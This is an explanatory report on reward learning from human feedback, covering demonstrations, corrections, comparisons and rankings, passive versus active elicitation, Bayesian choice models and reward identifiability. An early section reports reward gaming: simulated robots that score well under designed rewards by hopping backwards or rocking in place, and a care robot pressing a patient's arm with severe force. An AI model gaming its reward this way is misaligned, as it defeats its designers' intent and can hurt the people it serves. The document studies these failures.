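# Passive and Active Human Feedback in Reward Learning: Demonstrations, Corrections and Rankings

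## What is reward learning, and what do passive and active mean in it?

Reward learning is a family of artificial intelligence methods for inferring what people want from their feedback. These methods produce a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it matches a person's wishes. A robot or a language model can then use the scores in reinforcement learning, where it tries different behaviours and shifts towards those that score highest. To give feedback, someone may show a robot how to carry a cup, push its arm aside when it goes wrong, or pick the better of two recorded attempts, among other things. The person giving feedback is called the teacher, even if they don't intend to teach. Roughly speaking, roboticists call feedback passive when the system waits for it and active when the system requests it.

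### Why not write the reward by hand?

Programmers often write reward functions themselves, mostly by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) looked at published work on self-driving cars trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers behind eight publications explained how they had arrived at their reward functions. In all eight cases, they had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or the terms until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

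*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) groups the errors in such sums by cause. A traffic controller's reward may include the right considerations but weight them wrongly, for instance by putting too much weight on commute time and too little on avoiding the hard acceleration that raises carbon emissions. It may instead measure the right concept poorly, or apply a good measure to only part of the road.

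Language models now write reward code too, and their rewards often outperform human ones. But as with human-written rewards, a robot can still score well without behaving as intended. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested automatically designed rewards on simulated robots, and two people rated how natural the movement looked. On the walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75 per cent of the score from the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To check that training wasn't the cause, the researchers scripted two controllers by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable scores. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Both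 raters had also worked on the study, so their ratings are weak evidence on matters of taste, but hopping backwards is clearly not a natural way to walk.

Describing the goal more carefully does not reliably help either. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a language model to write reward functions for pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway driving. Even with an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the model often wrote a function no better aligned with it than when it had no description. Rewards learned from comparisons were much better aligned, though simulated teachers and language models made the comparisons rather than people.

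The earlier paper *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) had already suggested treating the written reward only as an observation about what the designer intended, made with particular environments in mind. If the designer never pictured lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour in every environment the designer considered. The system should therefore stay unsure whether lava is bad. On this view, a hand-written reward is one kind of evidence about what a person wants, and the obvious next step is to collect other kinds.

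### Trajectories, features, weights and belief

Most of the robotics literature shares a small vocabulary. A trajectory, written ξ, is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete movement of a robot arm from cupboard to table. Features are numbers that describe the aspects of a trajectory that might matter. For an arm carrying a cup of coffee, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a nearby person and how upright the cup stays. Each feature has a reward weight, which says how much the teacher cares about it and in which direction. The reward of a trajectory is then the weighted sum

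$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi) = w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + w_2\Phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

where Φ(ξ) lists the features added up along the trajectory and w lists the weights. Researchers usually cap the overall size of w, since doubling every weight leaves the order of the trajectories unchanged.

When the features are fixed in advance, learning the reward means finding w. If the features don't include the cup's tilt, feedback can't teach the system to keep the coffee in the cup. Larger systems, including those that train language models, often replace the weighted sum with a neural network that computes the score from raw data, but this requires far more feedback.

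The system can rarely determine w exactly, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every candidate set of weights. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a person guides a robot arm holding a mug along a path that bends away from a laptop and towards a human. The person may care about the laptop, closeness to the human, or both, or may simply like curved paths. The demonstration fits all of these rewards, so the belief keeps them all as possibilities until further feedback distinguishes between them.

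### Five kinds of feedback

A demonstration is a trajectory the teacher produces to show the desired behaviour. For example, someone uses a joystick to make a robot arm carry a cup from a cupboard to a table while the system records the movement.

In kinesthetic guidance, the teacher demonstrates by holding the robot's arm and moving it instead of using the joystick. The motors cancel the arm's weight, in a mode called gravity compensation, so that the arm follows the teacher's hand. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), Vanc, Behrens and colleagues had eight people teach a robot this way to pick up a peg, touch a measuring probe to a contact point and wrap a cable round a fixture.

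A correction changes behaviour that the system has proposed or already begun. In the running example of *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a robot brings a coffee mug down from a cabinet, but carries it too far above the table or at an angle that will spill the coffee. The person sitting nearby pushes the arm. A conventional controller treats the push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path as soon as the person lets go. Losey and colleagues' robot uses the push as evidence that its reward weights were wrong, and changes the rest of the movement accordingly.

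For a comparison, the robot shows the person two ways of bringing the mug to the table, say one low and slow and one high and quick, and the person picks the better one. The choice is easy to make, but Hwang and colleagues note that it carries at most one bit of information, the content of a single yes-or-no answer.

A ranking extends this to several options. The robot shows four ways of handing over the mug, and the person orders them from best to worst. That order implies the result of every pairwise comparison among the four, but the person has to keep all four in mind to produce it.

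### What the two words describe

The best-known version of the distinction between passive and active feedback comes from *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), published in *The International Journal of Robotics Research* in 2022. In this account, systems collect demonstrations passively and actively elicit preferences, meaning choices and rankings among trajectories that the robot displays.

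The labels depend on who controls the content of the feedback. During a demonstration, the robot lets the person show what they want without interfering, so it cannot probe the weights it is unsure about. If the person never goes near the laptop, the robot may learn very little about laptops. With a preference query, the robot chooses the trajectories, so it can pick two that differ in exactly the respect it needs to learn about. Bıyık and colleagues see the two as complementary, and their algorithm, DemPref, uses demonstrations first and preference queries afterwards.

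"Passive" and "active" describe the robot, not the person. The person is busier when giving a demonstration (passive feedback) than when answering a comparison (active feedback). In the study by Vanc and colleagues, wrapping the cable took about 24 seconds of continuous guidance by hand, and more than a minute with a joystick. Someone answering a comparison only watches two clips and picks one.

Some papers use "passive" and "active" to describe the human's role. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) calls labelers passive when they observe behaviour and active when they generate it, so comparisons are passive and demonstrations are active. It adds a middle category, co-generative, for cases such as corrections, where the person and the machine both shape the movement. Both usages are valid, but a claim about "passive data" can mean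 opposite things in two papers. From here on, "passive" means that the system records feedback it did not request, and "active" means that the system chooses what to ask about in order to learn more.

Even when "passive" and "active" refer only to the machine, the line between them is open to dispute. Merker and colleagues describe a robot that would "passively request" more demonstrations, although a robot that requests something is actively asking for it.

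### One model for every kind of feedback

A push on the arm and a choice between two clips look like different kinds of data. To learn from both, a system needs some common way of turning them into evidence about the reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supply one by treating every piece of feedback as a choice. The teacher picked one option, could have picked others, and tends to pick options that lead to high reward. In symbols,

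$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp[\beta\, r(\psi(c))]}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{C}} \exp[\beta\, r(\psi(k))]}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a teacher whose true reward function is r gives feedback c when the available options are the set 𝒞. The grounding function ψ maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, and r(ψ(c)) is the reward of that behaviour. The exponential function, exp, turns any reward into a positive number that grows steeply as the reward rises. The denominator sums over every option k in 𝒞 so that the probabilities add up to one.

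The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably the teacher's choices follow their reward. At β = 0, the teacher picks at random. As β grows, the teacher almost always picks the best option, so each piece of feedback effectively becomes a constraint that the chosen option must be at least as good as every other. In between, one extra point of reward multiplies the odds of choosing an option by exp(β), or about 2.7 when β is 1.

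Kinds of feedback differ in their options, 𝒞, and their grounding, ψ. For a comparison, 𝒞 contains the two trajectories shown, and ψ maps each to itself. For a demonstration, 𝒞 implicitly contains every trajectory the teacher could have produced. For a correction, 𝒞 contains every push the teacher could have given, and ψ maps a push to the robot's original path, smoothly bent to pass through the new position. A ranking also fits this framework as a series of choices, in which the teacher picks the best of all the options, then the best of those left, and so on.

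How much a choice reveals about the reward depends a good deal on the size of the option set. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. A person who compares two paths and prefers the one that avoids the rug has ruled out rewards that favour walking on it. Both paths end at the goal, so the choice doesn't show whether the goal matters. A demonstration of the rug-free path provides more information, because the person could also have stopped short of the goal or grazed the edge of the rug, and did neither. To use this extra information, the system has to assume which alternatives the person considered, and a wrong assumption can lead it to the wrong reward.

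The model also covers behaviour that nobody meant as feedback, which Jeon and colleagues call leaked evidence. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on. Shoes lined up by the door suggest that somebody prefers them that way.

Once the system has observed a choice, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) \cdot P(r)$$

Here P(r) is the probability the system assigned to reward function r before observing the choice, and ∝ means "proportional to". The update raises the probability of reward functions that made the observed choice likely and lowers the probability of the others.

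Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula for a teacher who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. Among all choice patterns with that average, the formula gives the one that makes the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin means a lower β. This derivation is a reason to start from the model, but it falls short of evidence that people behave this way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the two-option version, known as the Bradley–Terry model, but acknowledge that its assumptions can be limiting. A single β also implies that the teacher attends equally to everything. Merker and colleagues instead give each feature its own coefficient, so the model can describe a teacher who is careful about the laptop but does not notice how close the cup comes to a bystander.

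Still, even the simple version can identify questions that would teach a robot little. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car that needs to know how fast its owner would like to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Splitting the range in half suggests asking "24.9 or 25.1?", but a person can't tell those speeds apart. Their rewards are nearly equal, so the formula gives each answer a probability of about one half, and the car would learn almost nothing from the reply.

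The formula is the same whoever starts the exchange, but the option set 𝒞 is determined differently. The system chooses the options in an active query, but has to accept those available to the teacher in an unprompted demonstration.

### A cup, a laptop and three routes

For example, suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee past an open laptop and can take one of three routes: a wide detour, a middle route, or straight over the keyboard. The teacher has one of two reward functions. Under reward A, the teacher wants to protect the laptop, and the routes score 2, 1 and 0. Under reward B, the teacher wants the coffee quickly, and the routes score 0, 1 and 2. Each route has two features, a clearance score and a speed score. Reward A gives clearance a weight of 1 and speed a weight of 0, and reward B does the reverse.

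The table gives the scores, together with the probability that the teacher would choose each route from all three when β is 1.

| Route | Score under A | Score under B | Chosen if A is true | Chosen if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 2 | 0 | 67% | 9% |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 24% | 24% |
| Straight | 0 | 2 | 9% | 67% |

The first percentage, for example, is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1) + exp(0)), or 7.39 / 11.11. A more reliable teacher, with β = 3, would choose the preferred route 95 per cent of the time, and one with β = 0 would choose each route a third of the time.

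Real problems are far larger, but the arithmetic is the same. Merker and colleagues use 50,000 trajectories for each of their simulated tasks, and the weights can take any value within the cap.

Before any feedback arrives, the system assigns equal probability to A and B. That is one bit of uncertainty, so no demonstration, correction or answer can be expected to remove more than that.

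## Does the form of feedback decide whether it is passive or active?

The form of feedback does not decide whether it is passive or active. Many robotics systems collect demonstrations passively and request rankings actively, but either form can be collected either way. In one experiment by Jeon and colleagues, a simulated robot actively requested demonstrations. It considered possible start and goal points on a coloured grid and chose the pair whose demonstration it expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. A simulated teacher then demonstrated the best route between them.

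Switching a robot off is the reverse case. The person chooses between two options, much as they would when comparing two clips, but nobody asked them to choose. Kaufmann and colleagues cite 2021 work by Kahn and colleagues, in which a robot learned to navigate from such stops.

Even the form of feedback can depend on how the system interprets the data. When a person edits a robot's planned movement, one system may treat the edited version as a demonstration, and another may treat it as the winner of a comparison with the original plan. Jeon and colleagues describe both interpretations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) similarly treats a demonstration from a perfectly reliable teacher as a long list of comparisons.

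### Three questions behind the two words

The terms "passive" and "active" conflate three questions: who starts the exchange, who chooses what the feedback is about, and whether the person intends to teach.

It is usually easy to tell whether the person or the robot initiated the feedback. A person initiates it by pushing a robot's arm unprompted, for example, whereas a robot initiates it by showing two clips and waiting for an answer. The distinction is slightly less clear in laboratory studies, because an experimenter generally tells participants to give demonstrations. "Unrequested" therefore means only that the learning system did not request the feedback.

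People and systems often share the choice of content. On Jeon and colleagues' grid, the robot picked the start and the goal, and the teacher picked the path between them. In a correction, the person reacts to the robot's plan but picks the moment and direction of the push. In a comparison, the system picks everything except the answer. A teacher can also pick content because it is informative, so informative feedback doesn't have to come from the learner's own questions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* selects environments and pieces of feedback from the teacher's side to reveal as much as possible about the reward.

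Kaufmann and colleagues also classify feedback by whether the person means to teach. They separate pedagogical feedback, which is meant to convey the reward function, from literal feedback, which is a by-product of someone trying to get what they want. A person teaching a robot to avoid a laptop might exaggerate the detour to make it clear, but would just walk round the laptop when fetching their own coffee. The distinction comes from Milli and Dragan, who argued in 2020 that people may act differently when they mean to teach. They also found that a system can infer the reward better by assuming literal intent, even when the person is in fact teaching.

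### The same form collected in three ways

The table below sorts systems by the form of feedback they used and how they obtained it. The middle column covers any request whose content the system did not choose for its informativeness, whether or not the choice was random. INQUIRE appears in every row of the last column. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), who developed it, noted that earlier robots optimised their questions within one type of feedback, such as demonstrations, preferences or corrections. INQUIRE also chooses the type, by estimating how much information it would gain from each.

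| | Unrequested | Requested at random | Requested for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The demonstrations that DemPref starts from (Bıyık and colleagues) | No clear case | Routes between points the robot picked (Jeon and colleagues); INQUIRE (Fitzgerald and colleagues) |
| Corrections | Pushes on a moving arm (Losey and colleagues) | A proposed arm movement for the person to improve (Jeon and colleagues) | INQUIRE (Fitzgerald and colleagues) |
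| Rankings and comparisons | Stops, read as comparisons (Kahn and colleagues) | Randomly selected comparisons of Atari play (Ibarz and colleagues) | DemPref's preference queries (Bıyık and colleagues); INQUIRE (Fitzgerald and colleagues) |

Some of these entries fit better than others. The robot that Merker and colleagues describe, which would "passively request" more demonstrations, comes closest to filling the empty cell. For the requested correction, Jeon and colleagues give an example in which a robot arm presents a movement that stays too close to the table and asks the person to improve it, but they give no rule for choosing which movement to present. In coactive learning, a related method, the system repeatedly proposes a solution that the user may correct. Its proposals are attempts at the task, so any information they draw out is incidental.

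Unrequested comparisons are the hardest to find. Stopping a robot can be treated as one, but the person doesn't see two clips, so the system has to supply the second option by working out what would have happened otherwise. A plainer example is telling a household robot that it handled the duster much better than last time, though the system must be able to interpret the remark and remember the earlier occasion.

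### Proactive and reactive feedback

The duster example comes from Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a framework that they revised in 2025. They surveyed 141 papers and settled on nine dimensions along which feedback can vary. Three of these concern the person:

- intent, meaning whether the person is evaluating, instructing, describing or has no intention of giving feedback
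- expression form, which is explicit or implicit
- engagement, which is proactive or reactive

Another three concern the interface. Feedback can judge one behaviour alone or relative to another. It can address a whole piece of behaviour, a single feature of it, or the feedback process itself, as when someone warns that they have trouble seeing small objects. It can refer to behaviour the person observed or imagined. The last three, which matter mainly for training the reward model, are how long a stretch of behaviour the feedback covers, how many answers are possible, and whether this feedback is the only source of reward.

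Engagement is the dimension that corresponds to passive and active collection. Proactive feedback is what a person volunteers, and robotics papers call it passive because the robot waits for it. Reactive feedback answers a query, and Metz and colleagues include crowd workers' routine labelling in this category. They also recognise that the form of feedback does not decide which kind it is. For example, people usually give numerical ratings when a system asks for them, but the same ratings are proactive if the interface lets people choose which moment to rate.

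Kaufmann and colleagues' own scheme divides people differently, by whether they watch behaviour or produce it. *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) applies this scheme to the training of language models. A crowd worker who compares two chatbot answers is an observer under Kaufmann and colleagues' scheme and a reactive teacher under Metz and colleagues'. In the robotics sense, the same comparison is active feedback if the system picked the two answers to learn more.

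The engagement dimension also has a formal side. Metz and colleagues call the behaviour that a piece of feedback is about its target, 𝒯. They describe where targets come from as follows:

$$\mathcal{T} \sim \begin{cases} \mathbb{T} & \text{if the feedback is reactive} \\ \mathbb{T}_H \neq \mathbb{T} & \text{if the feedback is proactive} \end{cases}$$

The symbol ∼ means "is drawn from". 𝕋 is the system's distribution of targets, which gives the probability that each behaviour comes up in a query. 𝕋 is known because the system selects the queries. When people volunteer feedback, the targets come from a human distribution, 𝕋_H, which is unknown to the system.

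Suppose a robot delivers 100 cups of coffee and its owner dislikes ten of the deliveries. If the robot asks about ten deliveries at random, it should expect about one complaint. If it instead waits for the owner to comment, the owner might complain about eight of the ten bad deliveries and praise only two of the 90 good ones. If the robot treated these ten judgements as a random sample, it would conclude that the owner dislikes 80 per cent of its deliveries, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

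Uneven sampling causes less trouble when the system does the sampling. A robot that asks about evening deliveries five times as often as morning ones can give each evening answer a fifth of the weight. To correct volunteered judgements in the same way, the robot would need to know that the owner comments on about 80 per cent of bad deliveries and about 2 per cent of good ones. The same problem affects chatbot users' ratings. Metz and colleagues suggest taking into account how often a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, since someone who rarely does so probably had a strong reaction when they did.

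The person's choice of what to give feedback on can also be informative. If the owner comments only on deliveries that pass near the laptop, the robot can learn that the laptop matters to them, whatever the content of the comments. Metz and colleagues suggest that this evidence could help a system model what the person wants more accurately.

### What silence can mean

In the coffee example, the owner said nothing about 90 deliveries, and 88 of those were good, so a delivery without a comment was 98 per cent likely to be good, compared with 90 per cent for deliveries overall. Metz and colleagues therefore say that a system can interpret a lack of feedback as silent agreement. That interpretation only makes sense if the person saw the behaviour and could have objected.

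The choice model used for other feedback can also assign a probability to silence. For a robot with an off switch, Jeon and colleagues treat doing nothing as one of the person's two options. Choosing "off" means the robot stays where it is for the rest of the task, and doing nothing means it completes its planned trajectory.

Suppose the robot arm carrying coffee past a laptop is about to go straight over the keyboard. That route scores 0 under reward A, which protects the laptop, and 2 under reward B, which favours speed. Suppose also that stopping the arm scores 1 under either reward, and that β is 1. A watching teacher would then stay silent with probability exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(1)), or 27 per cent, if A is true, and exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or 73 per cent, if B is true. A robot that started with equal belief in the two rewards should therefore raise its belief in B to 73 per cent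 if the teacher does not stop it.

If the teacher was out of the room, they would have been silent under either reward, so the belief should stay at 50 per cent. If there was an even chance that they were watching, the belief should rise only to 58 per cent. How much silence should change the belief therefore depends heavily on whether the teacher was paying attention, which is outside the reward model.

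A system that asks questions can avoid much of this guesswork by letting people abstain. Many comparison interfaces offer a third button for cases where neither option is clearly better. Kaufmann and colleagues report that systems commonly treat this response as meaning that the person likes both options equally. Some interfaces add a separate "incomparable" answer, and the system leaves those pairs out of its data. Either response shows that the person saw the question, which designers cannot assume about someone who never volunteered feedback.

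### Unrequested feedback can be deliberate

Proactive feedback can be explicit or implicit, but it is easy to confuse with implicit feedback because neither involves answering a question on a form. A user who presses thumbs-down without being asked gives feedback that is both proactive and explicit. A person who frowns at a robot gives proactive, implicit feedback, and may unintentionally reveal just as much.

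Implicit feedback can also be reactive. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 2020 system by Wang and colleagues that used active queries to learn a reward model from people's brain signals. The system selected what to ask about, but the person did not have to express a judgement deliberately. This is still active elicitation under the robotics definition.

Researchers draw the line between explicit and implicit feedback in different places. Metz and colleagues first define the difference by whether the person gives the feedback deliberately. Their formal definition, however, depends on whether the system can use the raw input directly, as with a button or slider, or needs another model to interpret it. Someone who tells a robot "I was not satisfied with the behavior" is speaking deliberately, but Metz and colleagues class the remark as implicit because software has to interpret it. Kaufmann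 and colleagues class natural-language feedback as explicit because the person gives it for the purpose of feedback. Their usage fits better with the question of whether someone means to teach, so this report uses "implicit" in their sense from here on.

### Sorting feedback by the task it sets

An older taxonomy leaves out the question of who starts. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, wanted to compare what different kinds of feedback require of people, which they went on to test in a user study. They sorted feedback by four features:

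- query size, the number of actions in the behaviour that the system shows
- response size, the number of actions that the person provides in return
- intervention options, the ways the person can select which parts of the behaviour to respond to
- response choice space, the number of different responses the person could give

These features produce four groups. Showing covers demonstrations, where the person sees no behaviour and produces an entire trajectory. In Categorizing, the person gives one behaviour a label, a reward or a punishment. Sorting covers comparisons and rankings. Evaluating covers corrections and critiques, where the person picks out parts of a behaviour to change or judge.

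The number of possible responses depends on the form of feedback. In a task with ten steps and four possible actions at each, a person could give 4¹⁰, or about a million, different demonstrations. A person correcting a trajectory in that task can intervene at any combination of the ten steps, which gives 1,024 combinations before counting the possible changes at each step. Ranking four trajectories allows 24 possible orders, and comparing two allows only two answers.

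None of these counts depends on whether the system asked for the feedback. In this taxonomy, a demonstration has a query size of zero, even when a robot has picked the start and goal, because the person sees no behaviour first. Koppol and colleagues intended their description to work for both active and passive learning. For active learning, they add only the learner's current state, as far as the person can see it, because the learner changes from one query to the next.

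Koppol and colleagues' features describe the work a person must do, while Metz and colleagues' engagement dimension describes how the cases reached that person. A robot designer needs both taxonomies, because a volunteered correction and a requested one may involve the same push on the robot but require different statistical treatment.

Some disagreements about form remain even after counting features. Koppol and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a critique that divides its trajectory into an acceptable part followed by an unacceptable one, so the timing of the stop matters a great deal. Jeon and colleagues consider only whether the person would rather have the robot stop or continue.

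### Are random questions passive?

Authors also disagree about how to classify answers to questions that a system asks without trying to make them informative. Metz and colleagues count these answers as reactive because the person is responding to a query, whether the distribution of targets, 𝕋, is a random sample of the agent's behaviour or the product of a more sophisticated strategy. Koppol and colleagues, by contrast, equate training on curated datasets with passive learning. Someone who labels a fixed batch of images for such a dataset answers one question after another, but the learner did not choose the images.

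Both usages can appear in the same paper. Kaufmann and colleagues define active learning as the strategic selection of data and contrast it with learning from a batch of labels fixed in advance, but their overview of query selection in active learning includes two systems that select queries at random. Jeon and colleagues say that their robot arm "actively" provides a movement for the person to improve, but they describe no strategy for selecting it.

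These papers use "active" in different senses. Random queries are active if the word refers to who starts the exchange, but not if it refers to a learner choosing content in order to learn more. The second meaning is more useful for studying information, but calling random queries passive would group them with spontaneous pushes and frowns, where the system has no information about how the cases were selected. It is therefore clearer to treat random queries as a separate category.

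The label matters when a paper reports that active learning outperformed passive learning. If the passive system asked the same number of random questions of the same form, the experiment isolates the benefit of choosing questions well. If the passive system only received demonstrations, the two systems differ in the form of the feedback, who started the exchange and how the content was chosen. The result could still help someone decide which system to build, but it would not show that better questions caused the improvement.

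### The choice of feedback type is evidence too

When a robot accepts several kinds of feedback, the person has to decide which kind to give. Jeon and colleagues call this decision the meta-choice and argue that it reveals something about the reward. For example, if a robot responds to pushes as well as to an off switch, switching it off also suggests that the person thought no available push would be better.

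To use this evidence, Jeon and colleagues model the person as choosing in two stages. They first choose a type of feedback and then choose a particular response of that type. The first stage has the same exponential form as other choices:

$$P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid r) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta_0\, \mathbb{E}[r(\xi) \mid \mathcal{C}_i]\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\beta_0\, \mathbb{E}[r(\xi) \mid \mathcal{C}_j]\right)}$$

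Here 𝒞ᵢ is the set of responses available within feedback type i, such as all possible pushes. The expression 𝔼[r(ξ) | 𝒞ᵢ] is the average reward of the behaviour that would result if the person used that type, allowing for mistakes in carrying it out. The sum runs over all available types. A separate rationality coefficient, β₀, governs the choice of type, so the model can represent someone who knows that a push would be best but pushes clumsily.

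In a test of this idea, a simulated robot had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding lava. A simulated person could either correct the robot or turn it off. In one layout, every available correction led through lava, so the best choice was to turn the robot off. A robot that also considered the corrections the person could have made became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the stop. In the other layout, the best choice was a correction. The robot could then infer that reaching the goal mattered, because the person had corrected it instead of turning it off.

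Using the meta-choice also reduced the robot's regret on new grids, meaning the reward it lost by acting on what it had learned instead of on the true reward. The advantage grew with β₀ and disappeared when β₀ was zero, since the simulated person then chose the type of feedback at random. The simulated people followed the same formula that the robot used to interpret them, so the experiment shows how much the evidence could help, but not whether real people choose this way.

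The method can also mislead the robot. In a further simulation, Jeon and colleagues had the robot assume the wrong value of β₀. The error did little harm when the person chose the type of feedback with at least moderate care. When the person chose at random and the robot treated the choice as informative, the robot's belief became very inaccurate and its regret was high. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to ignore the meta-choice for people who seem poor at making it. The robot could also misread a choice made to avoid effort, such as pressing the off switch because the arm is too heavy to push, and they suggest extending the model to include effort.

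This evidence disappears when the system picks the type of feedback. If a robot asks for a demonstration and the person provides one, the person has not turned down a correction or a comparison, so the system can't infer anything about what they want from the type. But the system can request whichever type it estimates will be most informative, as INQUIRE does. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a 2023 system by Mehta and Losey that instead lets people choose between demonstrations, comparisons and corrections. Such a system could learn from the choice itself, but it might never receive the most informative type of feedback.

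## What can a system learn from demonstrations?

A demonstration shows how the teacher balanced their wishes in one situation, with the controls they had. A few demonstrations can rule out most candidate reward functions, but they reveal little about situations they don't cover. Demonstrations can also mislead the system, because people sometimes demonstrate something other than what they want. Inferring reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from reward to behaviour.

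### From one detour to a belief

The Bayesian version applies Bayes' rule to each demonstration. The belief before any demonstration is the prior, the probability of the demonstrated trajectory under reward r is the likelihood, and the updated belief is the posterior. For n demonstrations, ξ₁ to ξₙ, the rule is

$$P(r \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid r)$$

where ∏ means that the system multiplies the likelihoods of all the demonstrations together.

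In the coffee example, rewards A (protect the laptop) and B (speed) each start with a probability of 0.50. The teacher now guides the arm along the wide detour. With β at 1, the likelihood of this demonstration is 67 per cent under A and 9 per cent under B. Multiplying each likelihood by the prior gives 0.333 and 0.045, and rescaling these to add up to one gives A a probability of 0.88. The system's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits.

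If β is 0.1, the teacher's choices are close to random. The likelihoods are then 37 and 30 per cent, and the same detour raises the probability of A only to 0.55. The teacher would have to show ten detours to raise it to 0.88. If they show the middle route, the probability of A doesn't change, whatever β is, because both rewards make that route equally likely.

The likelihood has a denominator that sums over everything the teacher could have done, and some systems leave it out. Bıyık and colleagues do so in their formula for the initial belief, which multiplies the prior by exp(β · reward of the demonstrations). This doesn't change the relative probability of rewards A and B, because their denominators are equal. But suppose a third candidate, reward C, gives every route a score of 2 because the teacher only cares that the coffee arrives. A teacher with reward C would pick the detour a third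 of the time, so after one detour A should be twice as probable as C. Without the denominator, A and C are equally probable. Leaving it out therefore favours rewards that give every option a high score.

In a real task, the teacher could have produced far too many trajectories to list. A common solution is to treat the demonstration as a series of small choices, one for each action. Each action is scored by its Q-value, the total reward the teacher can expect from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. Computing Q-values from a reward requires solving the whole planning problem, and many earlier methods repeated this for every candidate reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that instead learns a belief about the Q-values and derives the rewards from it, which takes one subtraction per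 action. It was the first Bayesian method to learn from the raw pixels of Atari games. After 20 demonstrations by a simulated expert, it scored 19.7 points at Pong, compared with 20.0 for a strong method that keeps no belief about the reward.

### What teachers leave out or repeat

When the teacher chooses what to show, the data cover only the situations that the teacher thought of or encountered. Bıyık and colleagues describe someone teaching a car to merge by demonstrating in front of a few other vehicles. The car later meets an aggressive driver, unlike any in the demonstrations, and causes an accident by copying what it saw. Dangerous situations are often rare in everyday driving, so demonstrations the system didn't request may include the fewest examples of situations where mistakes are most harmful.

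A belief over rewards at least makes such gaps visible. In one test by Bajgar and colleagues, an expert gave five demonstrations of five steps each on a grid of 64 squares, so at least 39 squares went unvisited. The researchers then scored the behaviour that was best under the true reward, using the belief inferred from these demonstrations. It scored badly, particularly in the worst tenth of cases, because it crossed squares where the demonstrations had not ruled out penalties. A cautious robot would keep to the ground it has seen and might miss better routes.

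Teachers also repeat themselves, but the multiplication in Bayes' rule assumes that each demonstration is a decision made independently of the earlier ones. On that assumption, a second detour raises the probability of reward A from 0.88 to 0.98. If the teacher only repeated the movement out of habit, the probability should have stayed at 0.88. Even when repeats are independent, each one soon adds less information. With β at 1, the first detour removes 0.47 bits of uncertainty and the third about 0.1. No number of detours round the laptop will show how close the cup may come to a bystander.

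One remedy is to demonstrate in varied environments. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) points out that people find it hard to design an informative set of environments, and that building several physical ones may take too much time or money.

### Rewards that no number of demonstrations can separate

More demonstrations cannot help a system distinguish between rewards that produce the same behaviour. In the coffee example, adding ten points to all three routes under reward A leaves the teacher's probabilities of choosing them at 67, 24 and 9 per cent, because the extra factor of exp(10) cancels from the numerator and denominator.

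Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the general limit. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ, and that the expert's behaviour follows the multi-step version of the exponential choice model. Let V*(θ) be the best value the expert can achieve in a given environment, counting a small bonus for varied behaviour. Let H(θ) be the matrix of its second derivatives, which measures how strongly the expert's behaviour responds to changes in the weights. For a change v in the weights,

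$$v^\top H(\theta)\, v = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{demonstrations in this environment carry no information about } v$$

A value of zero means the expert would act the same way with or without the change, so the system can't detect the change no matter how many trajectories it collects.

Villin and colleagues name two sources of such changes. One is a reward attached to states that nobody can reach. If a shelf keeps the arm away from the keyboard during every demonstration, the system cannot learn how bad crossing the keyboard would be, which matters once someone removes the shelf.

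The other is potential shaping, which assigns each state a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential at each step to the reward. Suppose the robot gains a point whenever the cup moves onto a tray and loses a point whenever it comes off. If every delivery starts and ends with the cup off the tray, these points cancel out and the best route stays the same. In another kitchen, where a delivery may end with the cup on the tray, they no longer cancel, and a robot that had learned the shaped reward would favour leaving the cup there too strongly.

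This ambiguity is harmless while the robot stays in the environment where it learned, but becomes a problem when the robot moves to a different one. The solution is to observe the expert in environments that work differently. Villin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

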